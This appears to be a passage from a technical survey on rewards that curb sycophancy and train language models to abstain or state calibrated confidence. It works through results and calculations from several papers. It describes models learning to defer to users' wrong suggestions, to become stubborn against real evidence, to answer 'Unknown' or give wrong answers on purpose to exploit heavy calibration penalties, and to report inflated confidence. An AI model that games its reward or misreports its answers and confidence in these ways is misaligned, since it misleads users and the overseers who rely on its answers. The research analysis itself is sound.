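3. Sycophancy replaces the opinion with the user's at some fixed rate and has no other effect.

Under these assumptions, in a very large group, following the user provably earns less reward on average than answering honestly, even if part of the group is already following the user.

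The theorem compares average rewards, and Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that training reduces sycophancy. The theorem also assumes that the predictions already account for sycophantic responses, which may not be true early in training. If 70% of the group repeats the user's answer while the predicted share is still 50%, repeating it earns log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. In four of five training runs with versions of this reward, sycophancy did rise before it fell.

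The reward is also the same for a group that reports its beliefs and a group that always reports the opposite. The team relies on the starting model being mostly honest to avoid the second outcome.

In the main experiment, the user's remark changed SmolLM3-3B's answers on 23% of test questions before training with the Truth Serum and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the remark present rose from 80% to 93%. A binary reward for correct answers, which requires labels, reduced the share of changed answers to 5% and raised accuracy by 17 points. Supervised training on labelled examples did slightly better than either and used about one eightieth of the computation of the Truth Serum, which is therefore mainly of interest where labels are scarce.

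It also worked poorly on four other models. Three showed no significant improvement on the same questions. The fourth, Phi-3, eventually collapsed, which made it give the same answer with and without the user's remark, so the team chose an earlier version by checking accuracy against the labels.

Further runs cast doubt on the theory's explanation of the success. As the theory predicted, removing the reward for accurate predictions made the model collapse onto one answer. But rewarding only accurate predictions worked nearly as well as the full reward, even though that part of the reward does not depend on which answer a response gives. A related method with a stronger guarantee for small groups did not reduce sycophancy significantly. The team suspects that the benefit comes from giving rarer answers more reward, but it trained each version only once.

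This reward does not depend on whether the answer is true, so a model that honestly reports a wrong belief earns the higher reward. The 4% figure also counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as sycophancy, so a model that ignored every correction would get a perfect score.

### Overcorrection

The main objection to all these repairs is that a model can become less sycophantic by becoming more stubborn. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user merely objected and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given real evidence. They then trained four models on examples in which the model had been right and should keep its answer, using DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses.

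On a fact-checking dataset, this training made Llama 3.1 8B give up correct answers 33 percentage points less often. It also made the model fix its wrong answers less often, by 54 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 49 points when the user presented it as their own view. The training examples contained only mistaken users, so a model that learned never to change its answer would have done well on them.

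The same training did not cause this damage on questions about obscure people and works, where it cut unsupported changes by 42 points and made the model respond to evidence about 10 points more often. On the fact-checking dataset, training on both kinds of example kept most of the gain in firmness without reducing the response to evidence. Across the four models and four datasets, however, Ma and colleagues found that combined training did not improve both behaviours in seven of 16 cases.

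Simple instructions can have the same side effect. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models not to defer to users, the models also accepted fewer answers from experts, textbooks and tools, which the instruction didn't mention. In the leading commercial models, the drop in deference to users and the drop in deference to other sources had a correlation of 0.87. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) had more success with a prompt that makes the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Across six models, this prompt reduced sycophancy to nearly zero without making the models less responsive to genuine evidence, while a direct instruction not to be sycophantic sometimes backfired.

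Models often produce confident "proofs" of false theorems, so Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements were true. The model overcorrected. According to a much-quoted figure from the paper, the share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5% after training.

The figure is correct but misleading, because the original model often ran out of space before giving a verdict. The published percentages imply the following counts.

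| Verdict | True statements, before | True statements, after | False statements, before | False statements, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 42 | 97 | 53 | 41 |
| "False" | 77 | 103 | 76 | 158 |
| None | 81 | 0 | 71 | 1 |

Among the true statements the model judged, the share it called false fell from 65% (77 of 119) to 51.5% (103 of 200). The comparison is imperfect because the statements the original model judged may have been unusual. But most of the apparent rise in false rejections comes from the model giving more verdicts of both kinds.

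The training did not penalise agreement either. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so c was zero. The result is therefore weak evidence that anti-sycophancy rewards cause overcorrection, and the experiments by Ma and colleagues provide much stronger evidence. The result does show that the trained model is still a poor judge, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

Their safeguards are still sensible. They trained on 3,026 pairs, each containing a true statement and a subtly corrupted version of it, so that always answering "false" would earn only half the reward. They also tested on equal numbers of true and false statements. On an existing benchmark that contains only false statements, the model's score rose from 40% to 87%, but they discount this because a model that always answered "false" would score 100%.

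Finally, Cheng and colleagues checked whether the model could still do mathematics. Its score on a set of competition problems fell from 69% to 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier version, trained the same way on fewer pairs, had fallen to 40% although its verdicts had improved. They recommend running such checks throughout training, mixing in ordinary mathematics problems, and using a stronger KL penalty.

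These measures do not stop the model from rejecting true statements, and the matched pairs may contribute to the problem. If someone presents a theorem as true, the suggested answer is "true", and the pairs set its reliability, s, at 0.5, although s is far higher in published mathematics. Cheng and colleagues calculate that if 1% of statements were wrong, only about 1.5% of the model's "false" verdicts would be correct. With evidence that weak, the honest answer would almost always be "true", but training on balanced pairs does not teach a model that.

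## Rewards for abstaining and for stating confidence

Under the repairs described so far, a model can give either its own answer or the suggested one. An unsure model could also abstain, or answer and state how likely it is to be right. Researchers have designed rewards for both, mainly to stop models from guessing. Their experiments include no suggestions from users, so only calculation can show what happens when a grader also gives credit for a suggested answer.

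### A stated price for mistakes

Under a binary reward, "I don't know" receives the same reward as a wrong answer, so a guess can't do worse than abstaining. With a penalty of λ for wrong answers and nothing for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above the threshold derived earlier, λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

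A fixed penalty suits only one kind of user, because someone brainstorming quiz questions can tolerate more mistakes than someone checking the load limit of a lift. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, therefore proposed stating in the prompt that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a chosen target, and that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. With that penalty, answering scores better on average than abstaining exactly when the model's confidence is above t. The idea comes from exams in which candidates are told in the instructions that wrong answers lose marks.

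Stating the target matters because a single model can then score best at every target. If the target is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Kalai and colleagues were concerned more with benchmarks than with training. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave some but could still score it below an answer containing errors.

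*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later paper by the same team, tested stated targets on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The prompts offered credit of t for abstaining and zero for a mistake, which creates the same incentive as penalizing mistakes, on a different scale. All four models abstained more often when the target was higher. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero on the penalty scale, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

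The paper also shows how using accuracy as the headline figure can discourage caution. When GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score under a rule that deducts 1 point per mistake rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

### Training one model to follow the target

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the same rule. They drew a random target for each training question, put it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. Their 4-billion-parameter model learned to abstain, but it did so about equally often whatever the target was. Even at a target of zero, where it should always have guessed, it abstained too much. They attributed this to the noise of training on so many targets at once and switched to a different method.

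He and colleagues found a more specific cause. The training divided advantages by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of a penalty in most groups, just as it does the size of partial credit. Doubling the group size to 16 did not help.

Without the division, though, a few questions with high targets can dominate an update, because a wrong answer loses 9 points at a target of 0.9 and would lose 99 at 0.99. He and colleagues therefore multiply every reward at a given target by (1 − t)^b. The factor is positive, so it never changes whether answering or abstaining earns more. They raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The table gives the rewards for a right and a wrong answer, with abstaining always at zero.

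| Target | Start of training (b = 0) | End of training (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and −0.11 | 0.9 and −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 0.1 and −0.9 |

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method, called RLEC, did respond to the target. As the target went from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, it responded to changes as small as 0.01, and raising a low target removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. The training reduced overall accuracy only slightly. At a target of zero, the model got 57.4% of all questions right, against 58.2% for a model trained with a binary reward.

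An accuracy of 81% still misses a target of 90%. The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On one benchmark of these, the model could answer fewer than 5% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average, about the same shortfall as for the model trained with a binary reward. On easy questions, a model can meet the target even if it can't identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The binary-reward model got 93% of a set of school mathematics problems right, so it met every target up to 90% just by answering. He and colleagues also ran each training set-up only once.

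Their ablations help explain a disappointing result elsewhere. With b fixed at 1, the model never learned to tell the targets apart. In the right-hand column of the table, a right answer always earns 1 more than a wrong one. If a group contains no abstentions, subtracting the group's average therefore leaves the same advantages at every target, so the model gets no information from that group about how cautious to be.

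Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the same reward and point out the same difficulty. The training made the model cautious. Prompted with the rule but not trained on it, the model answered 79% of a set of trivia questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. After the most successful version of the training, it answered 28% and got 22% wrong. But raising the target from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by only two percentage points, and by just as much in a control whose reward ignored the target. Differences between the training variants were inconsistent across three runs of each. The training was also short, at 504 questions, so the reward may not be the only reason the target had so little effect.

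They had more success by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a second copy to judge its answers. The system shows an answer only if the judge's estimate of the chance that it is right exceeds the target. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own estimate, the trained judge let through 30.9% of answers instead of 20.2%, and the share of errors among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Each judge took about 40 minutes to train, compared with roughly two hours for each reinforcement learning run.

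On a second set of questions, which it had not trained on, the judge still beat the filter on average but scored slightly below a system that always abstains. It lost some of those points because the grader accepted only listed spellings. When a person reviewed a sample of the grades, the judge's average score moved closer to zero but stayed negative.

### From every target to a stated confidence

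Wu and colleagues moved on to a method in which the model states a confidence, x, along with its answer. A program can then apply any target t, showing the answer if x is at least t and replacing it with "I don't know" otherwise.

This turns out to be the abstention reward again, averaged over all targets. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the scale in the right-hand column of the table, an answer that gets through earns y − t, and one that doesn't earns nothing. It gets through at every target from 0 to x, so its total over all targets is

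∫₀ˣ (y − t) dt = xy − x²/2.

Twice this total is 2xy − x², which equals y − (x − y)² because y is either 0 or 1. This is correctness (y) minus the Brier penalty ((x − y)²), a reward that Damani and colleagues proposed earlier in 2025 under the name RLCR. Stating a confidence of 70% amounts to choosing in advance to answer at every target up to 0.7 and to abstain above it.

As shown earlier, this reward averages p² for a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right, so the model's most probable answer gives the highest average reward.

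Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Calibration gap | Accuracy on other subjects | Calibration gap on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
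| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With RLCR, the model kept nearly all the accuracy that a binary reward produces, and its stated confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy on the training task. On unfamiliar subjects, the binary reward made calibration worse, while RLCR halved the original calibration gap to 21 points, which is still large. The model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to one question on those subjects often added up to more than 100%.

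Most of the improvement came from the reward, and part came from having the model write out an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Adding the same analysis to the model trained with a binary reward narrowed its gap on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, using the program described above to convert RLCR's stated confidence into a decision. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RLEC stayed closer to its targets, but RLCR scored higher when both right and wrong answers counted. With a 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC did better on both measures. RLCR's model also reported confidence only in tenths, so a user couldn't choose a value between 0.7 and 0.8.

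### Rewards for being wrong on purpose

A reward that combines correctness with a calibration penalty is safe only if the penalty isn't too heavy. Otherwise, it can lead a model to give an answer that is wrong by its own estimate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when this happens in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

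Doubling the Brier penalty is enough to make a model earn more by giving up on some questions than by trying to answer them. A model that honestly reports its probability p now earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, or 2p² − p. At 40% that is −0.08, whereas writing "unknown" with a confidence of 0% earns zero. The model does better by writing "unknown" on any question where it is less than 50% sure. With the unbounded logarithmic penalty, the break-even point is about 65%.

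Tan and colleagues let the reward for a right answer be any smooth function f(x) of the stated confidence, and the reward for a wrong one any smooth function g(x). Three conditions together ensure that the model never gains by throwing away a question:

1. At every x, xf′(x) + (1 − x)g′(x) = 0. This is the condition for honesty, since a model with a true probability of x then gains nothing from a slightly different report.
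2. f never falls as the stated confidence rises, and g never rises.
3. At a stated confidence of zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

Heavy penalties break the third condition. When the model reports honestly, its average reward is pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). The first condition makes the slope of this average f(p) − g(p), the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong. This difference can only increase as p grows, by the second condition. So if it isn't negative at p = 0, it is never negative, and a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward.

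With a weight of k on the Brier penalty, a right answer stated with zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0. If k exceeded 1, the wrong answer would earn more, so 1 is the largest acceptable weight, and it is the one RLCR uses.

To test whether models learn to exploit the loophole, Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each reward on several datasets. The last two columns are for questions like those of Damani and colleagues, with passages removed. The "hard" questions are those missing the most relevant material.

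| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, easy | Passages removed, easy | Passages removed, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Minus the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
| Minus twice the Brier penalty | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Minus the logarithmic penalty | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

In the last two columns, the model behaved roughly as the theory predicts. It lost a larger share of its accuracy on the hard questions, where giving up on the question gains the most reward. By the end of some runs, it was answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

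The mathematics results fit the theory less well. On hard Big-Math problems, the model was right about a third of the time, well below the break-even point of 50%, yet doubling the penalty did no harm. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero even on the easy problems, about half of which the model could solve. The habit may have spread there from problems it couldn't solve, as abstention spread from hard questions to easy ones in the experiments described earlier. The theory identifies the incentive but doesn't predict whether a model will learn to respond to it in a particular training run, a question Tan and colleagues leave open.

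Passing the test doesn't guarantee good results either. One of their safe rewards penalizes overconfidence especially heavily, and it cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. The difference in reward between right and wrong answers is −ln(1 − p), which for small p is about half of RLCR's 2p. A model that seldom succeeds therefore gains very little reward from getting slightly better. This could explain the drop in accuracy, but the team did not test that explanation.

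RLCR also gives a weak incentive to improve when confidence is low. Raising accuracy from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. With a binary reward, either improvement adds 0.10.

### Abstaining when a suggestion earns credit

The analysis so far assumes that every wrong answer earns the same reward. Suppose instead that a user has suggested an answer with a 25% chance of being right, and the grader gives that answer half credit when it is wrong. The effect of this partial credit depends on whether a wrong suggestion also incurs the penalty for mistakes.

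A grader that treats agreement as partly right might give 0.5 to a response that agrees with a false suggestion and penalize only plain errors. If the suggestion is right with probability s and the partial credit is c, deferring earns s + c(1 − s) on average. With s = 0.25 and c = 0.5, that is 0.625. Abstaining earns zero, so with any partial credit the reward never favors abstaining, even when the model gives the suggestion no chance of being right.

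The penalty also makes the model's own answer less attractive. That answer now earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, and comparing this with s + c(1 − s) gives a deference threshold of

(s + c(1 − s) + λ)/(1 + λ).

With no penalty the threshold is 0.625, as before. With a penalty of 1 it is 0.81, and with a penalty of 9 it is 0.96. But if the suggestion has a 25% chance of being right, the model's own answer can't be more than 75% likely. Deferring is then the best choice on every question once the penalty is above 0.5, so a developer who raised the penalty past that point to make the model more careful would get a model that always agrees with the user.

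In the earlier set of questions, q is spread evenly from 0 to 0.75. With a penalty of 1, an honest model would answer a third of these questions, at an average accuracy of 62.5%, and abstain on the rest. The model with the highest average reward instead repeats the suggestion on every question and is right on 25% of them.

The result is different if the penalty applies to every mistake and the credit is added on top, for example as a bonus from a separate reward model. A wrong suggestion then earns c − λ, or −0.5 with a penalty of 1. Deferring beats abstaining only when s is above (λ − c)/(1 + λ − c), which is one third for these values. When s is 25%, repeating the suggestion earns less on average than abstaining, so the model should do what an honest model would.

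Partial credit still distorts the model's choices when the suggestion is more plausible. If s is 0.4, deferring earns 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1 on average, so the model repeats a suggestion that is 40% likely to be right, although the penalty is meant to make it abstain below 50%. It also repeats the suggestion instead of giving its own answer when its confidence in that answer is between 0.5 and 0.55. A larger penalty shrinks both effects because the same credit offsets a smaller share of it. With a penalty of 9, repeating the suggestion beats abstaining only when the suggestion is more than about 89.5% likely to be right, compared with 90% if there were no partial credit.

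Credit from grading mistakes behaves more like this second case. If a grader marks one in ten wrong suggestions as correct and applies a penalty of λ to the others, a suggestion known to be false earns 0.1 − 0.9λ on average, which is negative for any λ above one ninth. A penalty for errors is therefore a reasonable protection against a slightly unreliable grader, but it fails when the grader deliberately exempts agreement from the penalty.

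### Stating confidence when a suggestion earns credit

RLCR has no abstention to compete with, so the model chooses only between its own answer and the suggestion. Its own answer, with an honest confidence, earns q². The suggestion earns s² in the same way, plus c whenever it is wrong. Deferring therefore has the higher expected reward when

q² < s² + c(1 − s).

If s is 0.25 and c is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.4375 and the threshold is its square root, about 0.66. A model with 64% confidence in its own answer therefore gives the suggested answer instead and reports its true confidence in that answer, 25%.

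That threshold is higher than the 0.625 of a plain reward with the same credit. Solving for c shows why. The smallest credit that makes deferring worthwhile is

(q² − s²)/(1 − s) = (q + s) × (q − s)/(1 − s).

The last fraction is the credit needed without the Brier penalty. The new factor, q + s, can't exceed 1, because the two answers can't both be right. RLCR therefore makes a model easier to sway, unless the two answers cover all the possibilities, in which case it makes no difference. In the planet question, the required credit falls from 0.625 to 0.5625. If a model gives its own answer 30% and the suggestion 10%, the required credit is 0.22 under a plain reward and 0.09 under RLCR.

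The difference is largest for suggestions the model knows are wrong, where the threshold rises from c to √c.

| Credit c | Plain reward, s = 0 | RLCR, s = 0 | Plain reward, s = 0.25 | RLCR, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

At half credit, RLCR has a higher threshold for a suggestion that is certainly false (0.71) than for one with a 25% chance of being right (0.66). This is because any partial credit breaks Tan and colleagues' third condition, which RLCR met with no margin. At a stated confidence of zero, a right answer earns nothing under RLCR, but a wrong suggestion now earns c. Among unlikely suggestions, the model therefore earns most from those it is certain are wrong. Tan and colleagues mention partial credit only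 as a subject for future work.

A lighter Brier penalty would help with that, since a weight of 0.5 allows a credit of up to 0.5 before the condition fails. But removing the penalty completely only restores the plain reward's threshold, so no choice of weight stops the model from deferring.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, separate the two rewards more thoroughly. Their model states its confidence before it answers. It is rewarded for stating a confidence that matches the share of right answers in the group, and separately for answering correctly. The confidence reward changes only the words that state the confidence. In their tests, training on mathematics reduced the calibration gap of a 3-billion-parameter model from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. Because the calibration reward no longer acts directly on the answer,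 it should not encourage deliberate errors or strengthen the effect of a suggestion. Partial credit in the answer's reward would still have the same effect as when the model states no confidence, with a threshold of 0.625 in the example.

A stated confidence of 25% is still useful because, unlike a bare "B", it shows users that they shouldn't rely on the answer. But it doesn't show them that the model had a better answer. A program that hides answers below 50% would show this user nothing, even though the model assigned 64% to another answer. Terven and colleagues' separate judge would have the same limitation, because it can only accept or reject the answer it receives.

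Even the warning depends on an accurate record of which answers were right. Suppose the half credit comes from a grader that marks half of all wrong suggestions as correct, and the Brier penalty uses the same marks. A suggestion that is right 25% of the time is then marked correct 62.5% of the time. The deference threshold falls back to 0.625, but the model learns to report 62.5% confidence in that suggestion.

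Neither kind of reward corrects a bias in how the grader scores answers. A penalty for errors can keep the model from repeating a poor suggestion, if it also applies to suggestions, and a Brier penalty can make the model report low confidence in it. To get the better answer as well, a developer has to remove the partial credit from the answer reward or stop rewarding a single choice. On a multiple-choice question, the model could state a probability for every option, a scoring rule could reward the whole set, and a program could pick the most probable option. Damani and colleagues consider this impractical for open questions, which have too many possible answers to list.

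## What miscalibrated confidence changes

The calculations so far have assumed that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident model might be right on 60% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and on 40% of those it gives with 60% confidence. It still correctly ranks its answers by how likely they are to be right. Another model might give every answer with 37.5% confidence and be right on 37.5% of them. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to trust.

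The calibration gap measures the first fault. Researchers often measure the second with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect ranking scores 1 and random ranking scores 0.5.

### What training corrects by itself

Suppose suggestions are right 25% of the time and wrong ones earn half credit, so the deference threshold is 0.625, and suppose a model is always overconfident by 0.2. On questions where its confidence is 0.7, its own answers are right half the time and earn 0.5 on average, while the suggested answers earn 0.625. Training therefore makes deferring more common on these questions, because the rewards depend on the answers and not on the model's confidence. The same happens at any confidence below 0.825, where the true accuracy reaches 0.625. The trained model therefore defers on the same questions as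 a calibrated one.

Training can correct miscalibrated confidence only if the same error applies to every question that shares a cut-off. Suppose the model is overconfident by 0.2 in history and underconfident by 0.2 in physics. Answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 40% of the time in history and 80% of the time in physics. With equal numbers of each, 60% are right overall, so a calibration test on the pooled questions detects neither error. If the model learns a separate cut-off for each subject, training can correct both errors. If it learns a single cut-off of 0.625, it defers too rarely in history and too often in physics.

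No cut-off can make up for poor ranking. The table uses the earlier set of questions, where the model's true accuracy is spread evenly from 0 to 0.75 and the suggestion is right 25% of the time. Each model gives whichever answer earns more on average, given what it can tell apart.

| What the model can tell | Accuracy, no credit | Accuracy, credit 0.25 | Accuracy, credit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact chance that its answer is right | 41.7% | 39.3% | 32.3% |
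| Only whether that chance is in the upper or lower half | 40.6% | 40.6% | 25.0% |
| Nothing | 37.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The model in the last row has to treat all questions alike. Without credit, it always gives its own answer. Once the credit passes one sixth, the suggested answer earns more than 0.375 on average, so the model switches to giving that answer on every question, and its accuracy drops from 37.5% to 25%. The model in the first row has lost only about one percentage point at the same credit.

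Better ranking doesn't always mean better accuracy. At a credit of 0.25, the model in the middle row can't pick out the extra questions on which deferring now earns more reward, so it is more accurate than the model in the first row.

Training can also improve the ranking itself if the model learns to detect signs that it has made a mistake, but this is a new ability and is harder to learn than a new cut-off.

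### Where the error comes back

A constant error in confidence starts to matter when the model is used on questions unlike those it trained on. Suppose a model was calibrated during training and learned to defer when its confidence was below 0.625. If it is overconfident by 0.2 in a new subject, it defers only when its true accuracy is below 0.425. If it is underconfident by 0.2, it defers whenever its true accuracy is below 0.825. The next table shows the results if the new subject has the same spread of questions as before.

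| Credit during training | Learned cut-off | Accuracy if calibrated | If overconfident by 0.2 | If underconfident by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 41.7% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 39.3% | 41.7% | 31.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 32.3% | 39.6% | 25.0% |

Overconfidence offsets some of the effect of partial credit, and all of it when the error in confidence equals c(1 − s), the amount by which the credit raised the threshold. At a credit of 0.25 that amount is 0.19, so an error of 0.2 restores almost all of the lost accuracy. Underconfidence increases the loss.

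This cancellation is unreliable, since the same overconfidence lowers accuracy by 2.7 points when there is no credit to cancel. It could also mislead a developer who removed a credit of 0.25 and tested the model on the new subject. Accuracy would fall from 41.7% to 39.0%, and the credit would appear to have been useful.

A confidence threshold in the prompt raises a similar problem. RLEC trains a model on many stated thresholds, so the model can learn which level of its own confidence suits each one. A consistent error in that confidence then does no harm on familiar questions. A model without this training can only compare the stated threshold with its own confidence. If it is overconfident by 20 percentage points and is told to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, it will answer questions that it gets right 70% of the time. With the matching penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, those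 answers score 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2 on average. Such overconfidence may partly explain why four leading models of late 2025 scored below zero at high thresholds.

An outside program with a fixed cut-off can't learn from rewards. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) ask how to choose the cut-off when the estimates may be wrong in either direction. In their example, the benefit of treating a patient who needs it is 19 times the harm of treating one who doesn't. If the estimates are calibrated, a doctor should treat patients whose risk is above 5%. If they may be miscalibrated, it is unclear whether the doctor should treat a patient whose estimated risk is 4%, because the true risk could be above 5%.

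Suppose the estimates can be off by up to 7 points, so this patient's true risk lies between 0 and 11%. If a needless treatment does 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 19 units of good, treating at a true risk of y has an expected net benefit of 19y − (1 − y), or 20y − 1. Treating a patient with no risk does 1 unit of harm, while failing to treat one with an 11% risk forgoes 1.2 units of benefit. A doctor who wants to limit the worst case should therefore treat, and the same comparison for other estimates puts the cut-off at 3%. Rothblum and Yona derive general formulas for such cautious cut-offs and find cases in brain injury data where using these cut-offs led to better decisions.

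For a program that shows answers only above 90% confidence, the same reasoning raises the cut-off instead, to 95% if the confidence can be off by 15 points. A cut-off of 62.5% would stay where it is, because the true accuracy could be equally far above or below it. But if the program's owner knows that the model is overconfident by 20 points, moving the cut-off from 62.5% to 82.5% corrects the error completely, and the owner doesn't need to consider worst cases.

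A learned cut-off can also become outdated during training. Once a model almost always or almost never defers on some kind of question, training is slow to change that behavior. If a later stage then makes the model more confident on all questions, the cut-off stays at the same confidence level, which now corresponds to a lower accuracy.

### Misjudging the suggestion

A model can be wrong about the suggestion as well. Let u be the amount by which it overestimates its own accuracy, and v the amount by which it overestimates the cue reliability, s. A model that calculates expected rewards from these estimates defers when its true accuracy is below

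s + c(1 − s) + (1 − c)v − u.

Suppose the model believes a suggestion is right 45% of the time when the true figure is 25%, so v is 0.2. Without credit, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.45. With half credit, it rises only from 0.625 to 0.725, because a wrong suggestion loses half the reward, and with full credit the error has no effect.

Equal overestimates of both answers cancel out only when there is no partial credit. With half credit, overestimating each by 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.625 to 0.525.

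Training also corrects a model that consistently misjudges how reliable familiar suggestions are. If the suggestions are right 25% of the time, deferring to them earns an average of 0.625, whatever the model believed at the start. The error returns when their reliability changes. For example, the image-rating model kept following its hints after researchers had reversed them.

Failing to tell good suggestions from bad ones is again the harder fault to correct. Suppose half the suggestions come from a user who is right 40% of the time and half from one who is right 10% of the time. At half credit, the thresholds should be 0.70 and 0.55, but a model that can't tell the users apart will apply 0.625 to both. The small models that followed sources with a stated accuracy of zero seem to have this fault.

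### Training that disturbs confidence

Training can also make confidence worse calibrated. One cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which also erases the size of partial credit, as described earlier. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event whose outcome was partly random. They rewarded the models using the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper.

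Their first, minimal model chose among 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. With the division, the model settled on 0.01 for every category with a true rate below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. Without the division, the stated probabilities matched the true rates almost exactly.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and all the probabilities in a group are close to 0.7. When the event happens, the higher probabilities earn slightly more. When it doesn't, they earn less, and by a larger margin, because −log(1 − x) changes quickly when x is high. The rule is proper because the larger losses on 30% of occasions balance the smaller gains on the other 70%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the gains and losses the same size, so the push towards higher probabilities has a weight of 0.7 against 0.3, however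 high the probabilities already are.

In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a certain cell trait. Its rewards were based on real laboratory results.

| | Calibration gap | AUROC | Accuracy at a cut-off of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions, with division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Artificial questions, without | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
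| Gene experiments, with division | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene experiments, without | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the damage. Overconfidence had also made the model's confidence scores poor at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct. If a model states 0.99 confidence both for a category it gets right 55% of the time and for one it gets right 95% of the time, adjusting the scores later cannot recover the difference.

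The result may not carry over to every reward for stated confidence. Here each group had a single outcome, and the rewards within it differed only because the stated probabilities did. Under RLCR, a group often contains both right and wrong answers, and this mix also affects the standard deviation.

Human preferences can also push stated confidence upwards. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a random confidence score to pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They then checked which response ArmoRM and Tulu-2-DPO scored higher. ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model, while Tulu-2-DPO is a chatbot that can act as one because it was trained on preferences.

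| | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the worse response, no scores shown | 8% | 25% |
| Preferred the worse response when it had a high score and the better one a low score | 59% | 36% |
| Preferred the high score on two copies of a good response | 97% | 60% |
| Preferred the high score on two copies of a bad response | 87% | 59% |

A reward model like ArmoRM gives credit for sounding sure, regardless of the response's quality. Chatbots trained on preferences also stated high confidence far more uniformly than the same models did before that training. If sounding sure earns the same credit for the model's own answer as for the suggested one, it doesn't affect which answer the model gives. But if a model learns to say "10 out of 10" every time, users can't use its stated confidence to tell which answers are more likely to be right, even if the model still behaves differently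 when it is unsure.

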